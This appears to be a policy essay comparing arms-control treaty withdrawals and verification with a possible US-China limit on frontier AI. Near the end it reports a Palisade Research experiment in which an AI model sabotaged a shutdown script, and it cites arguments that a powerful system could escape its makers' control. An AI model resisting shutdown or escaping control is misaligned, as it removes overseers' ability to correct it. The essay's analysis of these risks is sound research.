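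The timing of withdrawals is better evidence that the treaty held some members back. Scharre and Lamberth note that Finland and Ukraine suggested in 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, that they might withdraw. Finland stayed for another eleven years. It may have been reluctant to be the first state to leave a popular humanitarian treaty, and leaving as part of a group in 2025 would have been less embarrassing. But Finland may simply have thought Russia less dangerous in 2014, and neighbours that plan their defence together would have reasons to coordinate their withdrawals even if no one criticised them for leaving.

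Threat has a similar but much weaker effect on votes at the United Nations. In *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control*, Risse (2022) coded 1,178 arms control resolutions adopted after the Cold War. Overall, having a rival made no measurable difference to a state's support. But lesser powers that had a major power such as Russia as a rival voted less favourably on about two resolutions in every hundred. Risse argues that major powers can shape agreements to suit themselves, so their weaker rivals expect to lose more than they gain.

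The small effect may understate how much threats change commitments that require sacrifice. Voting for a resolution requires little sacrifice, and the five countries kept voting for the annual landmine resolution until shortly before they left the treaty.

Lebanon is the clearest case against the idea that threat alone determines whether states accept arms limits. For years it cited its security situation as a reason to stay out of the landmine ban, but it then joined during an armed conflict.

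Lebanon's experience of mines may have mattered more than its fear of attack. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by UN peacekeepers that contamination affected at least 200,000 people there, and EFE's *Líbano se adhiere al Tratado de Ottawa contra las minas antipersona* notes that the country already belonged to the cluster munition ban. Risse found that states with civil wars supported limits on conventional weapons somewhat more than other states did. Of the 122 UN speeches in which such states referred to their own conflicts, 116 mentioned benefits of arms control and 29 mentioned its drawbacks for their own armament. Lebanon fits this finding only loosely, because its main enemy was foreign and Risse found the opposite pattern for civil wars in the Middle East.

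Military value can also explain Lebanon's decision, since mines couldn't stop air strikes. Finland was in danger too, but it feared an invasion across a long land border, against which mines might help.

### One threat, different treaties

The five countries that left the landmine ban stayed in the NPT and in the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. They faced the same enemy in all four decisions, so the size of the threat can't explain why they left one treaty and kept three. Their choice also contradicts the common explanation, which predicts that they would give up the landmine ban last because it is the most purely humanitarian of the four.

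Several differences between the treaties could account for this. Poison and disease carry a stronger stigma than mines do. They would also be of little use to armies with modern conventional weapons, and NATO membership gave all five countries the protection of American nuclear weapons. Russia belongs to the other three treaties, so a neighbour that left one of them would give Moscow an excuse to leave too. Russia never joined the landmine ban, so the five lost no promise of Russian restraint when they withdrew. We can't separate these reasons by comparing the treaties, and all may have contributed.

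The nuclear commitment has also come under some strain. Hultman and Norris report that Finland plans to drop its ban on hosting nuclear weapons, and that Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, indicated his country might consider acquiring its own. Hosting an ally's weapons is different from building them, and Tusk's hint is far from a decision. But if Poland did pursue a bomb, it would defect from a security treaty that it kept when it left the humanitarian one. Hultman and Norris think the danger is greater because the guarantees that discourage states from seeking nuclear weapons are eroding.

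### Keeping members or choosing weapons

Selection alone could produce much of the apparent advantage of humanitarian treaties. Suppose the penalty from stigma is 2.5 units for every weapon, and ten weapons offer military gains of 1 to 10 units. Governments would accept bans on the two least valuable weapons and refuse the other eight. Both bans would last. Someone who compared them with failed limits on the more valuable weapons might conclude that stigma had made the difference, even though the stigma was the same for all ten. If an invasion next door raised one member's gain from a banned weapon to 5 units, that member would leave while the others stayed.

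The landmine ban has followed much the same pattern. Most of its members had little need for mines when they joined, and the great powers that wanted to keep the option of using them stayed out. When mines became more attractive to a few members, most of those members left.

In the example, though, governments wouldn't have banned even the two least valuable weapons without any stigma. A weapon of little value is easier to give up, but governments still need a reason to ban it. Before the landmine campaign, many armies kept mines that they rarely used, and the ban led its members to destroy most of them.

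The stigma against mines has also influenced some states outside the treaty. In 2014 the United States pledged not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula, which Scharre and Lamberth connect to the pressure the ban created. Ten years later it was sending mines to Ukraine, so the stigma's influence here also weakened when mines seemed useful in a war.

Humanitarian framing therefore probably explains much of why the bans exist, but less of why they have lasted. It may have delayed Finland's exit and helped keep Norway in, but most of the members that came to want the weapon left anyway. The bans seem to have survived mostly because they cover weapons that most members could do without, and because the powers least willing to give up those weapons are not members.

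## Which treaty terms affect what happens after a defection?

Negotiators can decide how a member may leave a treaty, who inspects whom and what follows a breach, but they can't change how useful a weapon is or which countries border a rival. The effect of these terms is hard to measure because states demand the strictest ones from the rivals they trust least. A strict treaty may therefore fail because of the rivalry rather than its terms.

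### Ways out

Many arms treaties have nearly the same withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), an article on what makes arms control last, finds this wording in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention, the INF Treaty and New START, among others. No court or other member has to agree that the events were extraordinary. North Korea used the clause to leave the NPT. The United States used it to leave the ABM Treaty, citing threats from other countries, and the INF Treaty, citing Russian cheating. A state that simply wants a banned weapon can therefore use the clause as easily as the victim of a breach can.

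A state leaving a treaty must usually give notice, which is three months under the NPT, six months under the ABM Treaty and two years under the Washington Naval Treaty. The delay gives the other members time to negotiate or prepare, but governments have rarely changed their minds during it. Of the withdrawals described so far, only North Korea's first, in 1993, was stopped before the notice period ended.

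Some treaties also have an end date. The first Soviet-American agreement on long-range missiles, in 1972, was to last five years. New START had a ten-year term and was extended once, for five years. An end date makes a treaty easier to sign when the future is uncertain. But the limits lapse unless both governments renew them, so either can let them end without having to defend a decision to leave.

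Other treaties don't mention withdrawal, so the Vienna Convention supplies the rules. Article 54 lets a state leave at any time if all the other parties consent. Without that consent, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give a year's notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that North Korea would need the consent of every other party, and the UN still lists it as a member. Article 62 lets a state leave because circumstances have changed, but only in narrow cases, and the other members of the landmine ban rejected Ukraine's attempt to use it.

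The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has no exit clause either, and no state has left it. Many members had less need to leave because their reservations let them retaliate in kind. Italy broke the protocol in Ethiopia while remaining a member, which suggests that a treaty that is hard to leave may keep its members without stopping them from violating it.

### Easy exits and hard ones

Humanitarian concern doesn't seem to make negotiators leave out exit clauses. In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied a random sample of 142 treaties and found an exit clause in 60% of them. Human rights agreements almost always had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. But most of the treaties in the sample have only two parties, and exit clauses are probably more common in treaties with more parties.

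Koremenos and Nau also found that negotiators adapt the withdrawal clause to the problem they expect. Where each party would be tempted to cheat while the others complied, treaties tended to require longer notice. Where governments worried that they or their successors would be tempted to abandon a promise, treaties more often had a waiting period, an initial period when no party could leave. The Paris climate agreement has a three-year waiting period. Huikuri (2023) contrasts the agreement with the International Monetary Fund, which members can leave at any time, and with the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects existing investments for 20 years after a member withdraws.

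In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy because it makes joining less risky. More states join, and they may accept stricter limits than they otherwise would. But a member can then leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and the others have less reason to commit to a treaty their partners may abandon. If the conditions for leaving are too strict, states may refuse to join, or may cheat when compliance becomes harder. They may also leave early. The landmine ban's rule against leaving in wartime encouraged frightened countries to leave before a war began.

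*The Irreversibility Paradox* concludes from six cases that more flexible agreements have proved more resilient. One case is the pair of pledges that Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev made in 1991 to withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons. Both countries made large cuts without a treaty or inspections, though American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises. The six cases can't show that flexibility was the cause, because they also differ in their weapons, their members and the politics of their time. In 1991, for example, the Cold War was ending and both leaders wanted to be rid of these weapons.

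### What inspections add

Inspections can help members tell an honest mistake from deliberate cheating, but false alarms make this difficult. Suppose, as an invented example, that one member in ten is cheating and needs four years to build a useful force. Inspectors visit every member once a year, with a 30% chance of detecting a cheat and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest member, perhaps because of poor records. Over four years, they would detect about 76% of the cheats but also flag about 19% of the honest members. Because there are far more honest members, only about 31% of the flagged members would be cheating.

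Suppose each alarm led to a second, closer visit that confirmed 90% of real breaches and wrongly confirmed 10% of false alarms. About 80% of the confirmed cases would be real. Without the second visit, members that retaliated after every alarm would mostly punish honest partners.

Inspections are also meant to give warning. One test of a verification plan, from an article in War on the Rocks, is whether it would detect a violation soon enough to be useful. American satellites met this test when they spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar years before it could have worked. The Biological Weapons Convention failed it because proof of the Soviet programme came more than a decade after the programme expanded.

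Many treaties have no such checks. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre gave teams of professionals and students two days to analyse its database of arms agreements. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by one of those teams (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their level of oversight. The strongest level is independent verification, followed by self-reporting, then consultation. Nearly 40% of the agreements had no oversight. The team counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

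These quick results have not been peer reviewed, and the categories look loose. The team's examples of independent verification include the SALT agreements, which the two superpowers monitored with their own satellites, and the INF Treaty, under which they inspected each other. The team also counts zero for the 2000s, which seems to leave out the 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone and requires its five members to accept international inspections. The drop after the 1990s is probably real, but its exact size depends on how one sorts the treaties.

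*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer measure. It scores 31 agreements on six features, including how deep inspections may go, how independent the inspectors are and whether visits happen automatically or only on request. Users can change the weight of each feature, and the ranking shifts accordingly, because "strict" has no single meaning. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that the best predictor of who inspects is whether a treaty has two parties or many.

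Self-reporting is a weak substitute for inspection. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to declare their laboratories and disease outbreaks every year. According to *The Irreversibility Paradox*, only 35 did so in 2003, and 98 of 185 did in 2022, the best year up to then.

### Does strict verification keep states out or drive them away?

Strict inspections might deter states from joining a treaty. Another team from the April event tested this by comparing how strict treaties' verification is with how many members they have and what share of signatories ratified them. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Programme* (2026) for its June conference describes the test but gives no result. A simple correlation would be hard to interpret, because some of the strictest inspections are in two-party nuclear treaties, which would have had only two members whatever their inspection rules.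 The Chemical Weapons Convention has demanding inspections and 193 members, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and 189 members. So strict inspections don't necessarily keep states out, at least when few states want the weapon.

Budlong found that a lack of verification was one of the conditions associated with longer-lasting arms agreements. She suggests there may be an ideal level of verification. Another possible explanation is that rivals who expect to be cheated insist on inspections, and their agreements are fragile for other reasons. Vaynman's 2026 book offers some support for this explanation. She argues that when domestic upheaval makes a rival's future conduct uncertain, states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive inspections, while those that already had informal understandings settle for light monitoring. Budlong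 also measured only how long agreements lasted, and an unverified treaty can last a long time because nobody can prove that a member is breaking it.

### When openness is a danger

Inspections can also expose a state to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it. A deal without inspections can hold only if

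δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is what the first state expects to lose by cheating. S is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for complying. The first state loses this reward if its arming succeeds, which has probability λ and is impossible to hide, or if the arming fails but the other side detects it, which has probability τ. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. G is how much better off the first state would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying to arm. As before, δ is the weight a state gives to the future.

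With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, S = 1, G = 5 and k = 0.05, the expected gain from cheating is 0.40. The state cheats if spies and satellites have a 10% chance of detecting a failed attempt, because the expected loss is 0.17, but it complies if the chance is 50%, because the loss rises to about 0.50.

Inspectors could raise the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, but they might also learn where a country's defences are weak. The other side could then gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal. For some weapons, any level of openness that would deter cheating would also invite an attack.

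Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had nothing left to hide, in their account, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, while Britain resisted them because they would have revealed its own military weaknesses. Limits on battleships were easier to agree on because spies could watch the shipyards. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without entering the other's territory.

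Iranian members of parliament made the same complaint in 2026 when they said that inspections had helped Iran's enemies choose targets, though they had other reasons to want the inspectors gone. The theory is less helpful on what happens after detection, because it assumes that a state caught cheating will soon suffer consequences. The United States publicly accused Russia over the 9M729 missile in 2014, but Russia kept the missile.

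### Precise rules and outside bodies

A clear rule makes a breach easier to recognise, but it also gives a reluctant member less leeway to remain in the treaty. For the University of Washington dissertation *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* (2022), Bang-Jensen gathered data on more than 4,800 withdrawals from treaties registered between 1919 and 2019, and trained software to label each treaty's text for features such as precise wording and delegation of authority to an outside body. Precision and delegation both significantly raised the likelihood that states would leave, while provisions for settling disputes may have lowered it.

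The dissertation contrasts Burundi and South Africa, which both came into conflict with the International Criminal Court while they were members. Burundi left. South Africa threatened to leave but stayed, and planned to use the treaty's dispute clause to ask another court how its obligations related to each other. The landmine ban is precise and has lost five members, which fits the finding on precision.

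Precise treaties with strong institutions also tend to require more of their members, which could explain the exits even if the wording had no effect. States left security treaties less often than economic, labour and environmental ones, so a pattern found mostly in those other treaties may not hold for arms control.

Budlong's results agree that arms agreements with dispute bodies lasted longer. But the bodies in the two-party nuclear treaties had no power to issue rulings. The ABM and INF treaties each set up a commission where the two governments could raise complaints, and neither commission settled the main dispute about its treaty. A commission like this is useful for honest misunderstandings, but much less useful when one side knows it is cheating.

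### What leaving costs

A state that leaves a treaty lawfully may still face negative consequences outside that treaty. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt looked for such consequences using the United Nations' record of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, which contains 74,255 ratifications and 572 cases in which one state left while others remained bound. Schmidt used the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave, because later exits might have been reactions to the first.

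The study counted how many of the leaver's existing treaties other states ratified each year. It compared members of the abandoned treaty with non-members matched on trade, power, type of government and past cooperation with the leaver. If both groups ratified at a similar pace before the exit and only the members slowed afterwards, the exit was the likely cause.

Over the seven years after an exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with the leaver, relative to non-members. The gap was 5.3% after one year and peaked at 9.8% after four. For an average treaty with 25 remaining members, the 7.9% drop means about 29 fewer ratifications out of 368. Non-members' behaviour didn't change, which suggests that leaving did little harm to the leaver's general reputation and more to its relations with the remaining members. The effect was larger for exits that drew more attention.

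The matched comparison makes this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after count, and Schmidt found no general drop in the years before exit. It is still unclear how far the result applies to arms treaties, because only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties and the study leaves out two-party treaties, which include most of the pacts between nuclear rivals. The closest case to an arms treaty that Schmidt examines is France's 1966 withdrawal from a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces. Other NATO members then joined fewer treaties with France, but had returned to the earlier level by 1972.

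A loss of this size might discourage a government from leaving over a minor grievance. It would hardly have deterred Finland, which feared an invasion and whose closest partners were leaving too.

### Responses short of ending the treaty

Members that want to punish a breach without losing the treaty need something smaller to withhold than their own compliance. Syria's voting rights were suspended, for example, and NATO refused to share data on conventional forces with Russia. Neither measure ended the violation, but the other members kept applying the rules to one another.

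The parties to the ABM and INF treaties had to improvise their responses to violations. A treaty could instead list the steps to take, and the War on the Rocks article suggests that parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what follows. Such a list might prevent an excessive response to a small violation, but a party that cheats carefully could also use it to work out how much it can get away with.

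An occasional paper from NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that this reluctance may prolong an agreement while betraying its integrity and harming American security. The criticism is strong where the violation gives the cheat a real advantage, as the Soviet biological weapons programme may have. It is weaker for Krasnoyarsk, where the United States waited six years with little military harm and the Soviet Union gave way.

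Treaties can also let the injured party loosen its own limits for a time. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 allowed its members to build bigger battleships if outsiders did, and in 1938 they used that right without leaving the treaty. According to the theory Helfer describes, a treaty should include such escape clauses so that it doesn't collapse, provided that using them burdens the state that does so. The record in other fields is mixed. Between 1950 and 1994, members of the world trade agreement GATT used its main escape clause 150 times. They were supposed to compensate the countries they hurt or face retaliation, but in practice both became rare. Human rights treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency. Stable democracies with strong courts are the most likely to use these clauses. Autocracies violate more rights during declared emergencies, including some that the treaties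 forbid them to suspend.

The landmine ban has no escape clause. If it had one, Ukraine could have suspended the ban lawfully, perhaps on condition that it mapped every minefield. But a ban that exempted countries under attack would restrain armies mainly when they have little use for mines.

### Weapons that no longer exist

Destroying weapons can preserve some restraint after a state is no longer legally bound. A state that has scrapped its stockpile, and ideally its factories, can leave a treaty in a few months but needs much longer to rearm. *The Irreversibility Paradox* treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, ranging from a country that has destroyed its weapons but can still make more to one that has also given up the means of production.

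How long destroying weapons delays rearmament depends on the weapon. Finland, which destroyed its mines after joining the landmine ban, doesn't plan to start producing new ones until two years after leaving. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty but kept the industries that built them, and the United States tested a new missile within three weeks of the treaty's end. Destroyed chemical weapons would take longer to replace, because many of the old plants are gone too.

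Scholars disagree about whether former rivals should keep some ability to rebuild their weapons. That ability may reassure them enough to disarm, since each could respond if the other cheated. In a crisis, though, the first sign of rebuilding could start a race to rearm.

Irreversible steps are also difficult to agree on and to check. In 2000 the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium from their weapons programmes. They originally planned to turn most of it into reactor fuel. When the American fuel plant became too expensive, the United States proposed diluting its plutonium and burying it instead. President Putin complained in 2016 that the United States could later recover the buried plutonium, and he suspended the agreement that October, also citing unfriendly American actions.

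Confirming that a country can't rebuild a dismantled programme may take years or decades, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Andreas Persbo Speaks at Cape Town Workshop on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. States often dismantle warheads late in the process, so they could return them to service if the treaty failed early. Researchers at the June conference in Uppsala proposed disabling warheads first, by letting ordinary hydrogen into the plutonium core so that it swells and crumbles. The idea is still theoretical. One problem is that, in their early simulations, the damage made no clear difference to the neutrons an inspector could measure from outside.

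## Would a limit on frontier AI hold or fail in the same way?

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits how capable an AI system a country may build. On 29 September, six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and covers no other country. The closest thing to arms control for frontier AI is the talks between the United States and China, which have so far produced promises about communication and military use but no limit on what either side may develop.

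### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The White House said its purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The governments also promised a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the first round, and the governments scheduled a second for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

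Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that for a US-China incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

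Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

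The Shenzhen understanding restricts how armies use AI but leaves both countries free to build whatever AI they like. Unlike most bans on use, this one would be hard to check, because a missile launch looks the same from outside whether a person or a program approved it.

Competition over the technology has meanwhile sharpened. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The day after the meeting, Trump said he would also bar American companies from building data centres abroad, though he admitted he had not yet discussed this with his advisers (TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit left the disputes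 over chips and export controls unresolved.

Relations are otherwise fairly calm. The two militaries held talks in November on crisis communication and unsafe encounters between their forces, and a senior Pentagon official said on 1 December Washington wants "strategic stability" with China (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. But according to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

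### Frontier AI beside older weapons

The table compares frontier AI with three kinds of weapon on the points that mattered most in the earlier cases. The entries are judgements.

| | Long-range nuclear missiles | Chemical weapons | Anti-personnel mines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States needed for a useful limit | Two, for decades | Nearly all | Many | Two at first, with help from others that host chips |
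| Gain from defecting | Limited while both sides can retaliate | Moderate | Low for most states | Disputed, from modest to decisive |
| Time from cheating to gain | Years | Months to years | Months | Possibly months |
| Detection | Good, by satellite | Fair, with inspectors | Poor for stocks, good for use | Good for large data centres, poor for what they compute |
| Civilian use | Little | Large chemical industry | None | Most of its use |
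| Lag of states outside | Years or decades | Short for industrial countries | Almost none | Months for China |

An agreement on frontier AI would resemble a nuclear pact in the number of states involved. Trump says no country besides the United States and China is close to the frontier, and most observers would agree with him. Having so few parties makes an agreement easier to negotiate, but one exit would end it. A national compute cap would also be a numerical limit on rival great powers, the kind of limit that tended to fail in Lippert's comparison.

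A bigger difference is how quickly a violator gains from cheating. The United States had years to respond to the Krasnoyarsk radar, but a large training run takes a few months, and its owner can then copy the finished system in hours. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that monitors who discover a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model learn something useful but too late to act on it.

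AI's civilian uses also make patience harder. The battleships that Japan gave up in 1922 would have earned it nothing in peacetime, but a country that accepts a limit on AI gives up medicines, software and tax revenue as well as military power. The reward for mutual restraint is therefore smaller than for most weapons. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump told a Fox News correspondent he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

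How far China trails depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from about four to fourteen months. On the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, Anthropic's best model scored 58 in late September, and the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its newest one. These scores don't convert neatly into months. The gap in chips looks wider, and Bessent says China is "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in saying so.

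If the gap in models is seven months, an American pause of that length could erase the lead unless China paused too. China might take longer to catch up, because followers learn from leaders and it would have less to copy once the United States stopped. The Washington Naval Treaty let the stronger navies keep their lead, and Japan eventually refused to accept that. A compute cap set at the same level for both countries would instead give the stronger one, the United States, more reason to leave, because it would have to idle more computing power.

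### A fixed cap loosens with time

A compute cap limits the computation used to train a system, not what the system can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a training run at the cap can produce a system that would once have taken 27 times as much computation.

Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency vary. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the computation needed to match a well-known image classifier from 2012 had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found a halving about every eight months for language models built between 2012 and 2023, a gain of nearly three times a year. Its range of five to fourteen months corresponds to gains of 1.8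 to 5.3 times a year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the gain had reached about four times a year.

The last column of the table shows when a training run within the cap could match the largest run so far, if governments set the cap at a tenth of that run.

| Gain per year | What the cap allows after 3 years | After 5 years | Years until the cap permits today's best result |
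|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 5 times as much | 14 times | 4.3 |
| 3 times | 27 times | 243 times | 2.1 |
| 4 times | 64 times | 1,024 times | 1.7 |

These figures may exaggerate how fast a low cap would loosen. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the improvement since 2012 to methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Progress on small models was much slower. A cap that kept runs small would prevent some of these gains and might slow research that needs large experiments. However, Daley points out that some systems become more capable when they use more computation to answer a question, which a training cap would not limit because it requires no new training run.

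Older limits didn't have this problem to the same degree. The INF Treaty banned missiles by their range, so a design improvement could turn a lawful missile into a banned one only by making it fly farther. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the parties to an AI agreement would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to hold capability steady. They would need to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, although much of the evidence would be secret and inside companies. Each cut would also give a reluctant party another chance to refuse.

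As the cap loosened, the agreement would gradually have to cover more countries. After five years at the same pace, a training run would need only 1/243 of the original computation, which many states and companies could afford. An agreement that needed only the United States and China at signing might then need dozens of members. Chip exporters and cloud companies might be able to delay this, but a two-country deal would probably not be enough for long.

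### Fear of one's own system

In the earlier model, c is the harm a state suffers from having a weapon. For landmines, it came mostly from stigma. For frontier AI, it could come from fear of the system itself, which one can estimate by multiplying the chance that the system causes a disaster at home by the size of the loss. For example, if leaders put the chance at 50% and the loss at 10 units (both invented numbers), c is 5.

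With the original payoffs, a state needs a c of 2 to hold back if its rival complies, and a c of 4 if the rival is armed and threatening. A state with a c of 5 therefore holds back either way, as it would under a non-reciprocal duty, but it does so to protect itself rather than out of concern for others.

Leaders who expect the winner to dominate the loser face different payoffs. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters after the Shenzhen summit. Suppose the temptation, T, rises from 5 to 9, and the payoff for complying while the rival builds, S, falls to −5. The state would then need a c of 6 whatever its rival does. The same fear would no longer be enough, and only the rival's ability to respond could keep the agreement going.

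Retaliation is a weak threat here. The repeated game assumes that a cheat gets T for one year and then suffers punishment. But a state that had won for good would get 9 every year, which is better than 3 a year however much the state values the future. Deterrence therefore depends on d, the chance that the rival detects the attempt early enough to catch up, which would leave both with 1. For a state with no fear of its own system, cheating is worth 9 − 8d a year, which is less than 3 only if d is above 0.75. If that fear, c, is 2, the required chance falls to 0.5, so fear and early detection can partly substitute for each other.

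American leaders currently seem closer to the second belief. Bessent says the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump calls the technology "almost completely good" while conceding that it has "some bad elements". Chinese statements mention both risks and benefits but reveal little about how Beijing weighs them. Some Americans are much more afraid. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, doubts humanity could keep control of systems a thousand times more capable than people.

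The two beliefs can also go together. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a system powerful enough to give one country a decisive advantage would also be powerful enough to escape its makers' control, and that racing to build it could provoke a war. They call the result a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer joint restraint to winning the race and builds only because it fears that the other will. In the model, this means c is larger than T − R. With T at 9, c must be above 6, so leaders would have to think disaster either likelier or worse than in the example.

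Rivals could also deter a state from building frontier AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state openly seeking dominance should expect others to sabotage it, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. This threat might restrain leaders who don't fear AI itself. But it would depend on rivals noticing in time and being willing to act, and the sabotage could start a war.

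### After a rival has built one

A state that fears its own AI systems may not keep to a limit once a rival breaks it, though the optimistic case assumes it will. With landmines, a rival's defection doesn't reduce the harm a state prevents by laying none, because each new minefield injures people who would otherwise have been safe. A dangerous AI system, however, might harm every country, including those that didn't build it. Once a rival has one, everyone is already exposed, so a state that still holds back prevents less harm than before.

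In the example, the rival's system gives everyone a 50% chance of disaster. If the two systems would fail independently, a second one raises the chance of at least one disaster to 75%. It adds 25 percentage points, compared with 50 for the first, so c falls from 5 to 2.5. Under the original payoffs, a threatened state holds back only if c is at least 4, so it builds. If both systems would fail for the same reason, the second adds no danger and c falls to zero.

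This calculation is too pessimistic if the disaster would destroy the country. Being armed is worth nothing if the rival's system has already destroyed the country, so the benefit of building shrinks along with the added danger. If the two systems would fail independently, these reductions cancel out, and a state that would hold back if the rival's system were known to be safe would still hold back. They don't cancel if the failures are linked, because building then adds no risk and the state gains from being armed whenever it survives.

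American and Chinese systems would probably share some faults, since developers in both countries use similar methods and learn from each other's models. If a rival's system ran for a year without a disaster, leaders would think it less dangerous to build their own.

Restraint that depends on fear could therefore hold well until the first defection and then break quickly. By contrast, years of mine use by countries outside the landmine ban had little effect on its membership until some members felt threatened themselves. Governments in an AI agreement might not tolerate frontier development by others for as long, because one that merely suspected its rival of building a prohibited system would have some reason to start building too.

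### Does the comparison with arms control fit?

The most hostile answer comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts and agencies hold American companies to it. They also argue that China is behind, so any rule that slows everyone helps it catch up. They instead want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking machines, cloud access and skilled people. They cite estimates that Western control of these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

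The record partly supports them, including Morrow's finding that ratification makes only democracies more likely to follow the laws of war. But none of the six security treaties ended because of cheating alone, and the United States lawfully left three of them. An AI agreement might be at least as likely to fail because a new American president wanted to leave as because a party cheated.

Dodge and Hochberg also think nobody could verify a limit, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email. This is a good argument against limits on how people use AI, but a weaker one against a compute cap, which concerns chips and electricity. They reply that computation doesn't lend itself to inspection or ceilings either, but their own policy requires governments to know where the chips are and who is renting them. They describe how badly this tracking works today, with servers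 allegedly diverted through Singapore and at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Those leaks would be a problem for both a treaty and an export ban. The ban's advantage is that it doesn't need China's consent, while a treaty could give inspectors access that spies don't have.

The section of Dodge and Hochberg's article that makes this argument was largely the work of Claude, an AI model, as a footnote discloses. The section also cites one of the better reasons to fear frontier AI, a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is very important, but they still recommend that the United States develop them as fast as possible.

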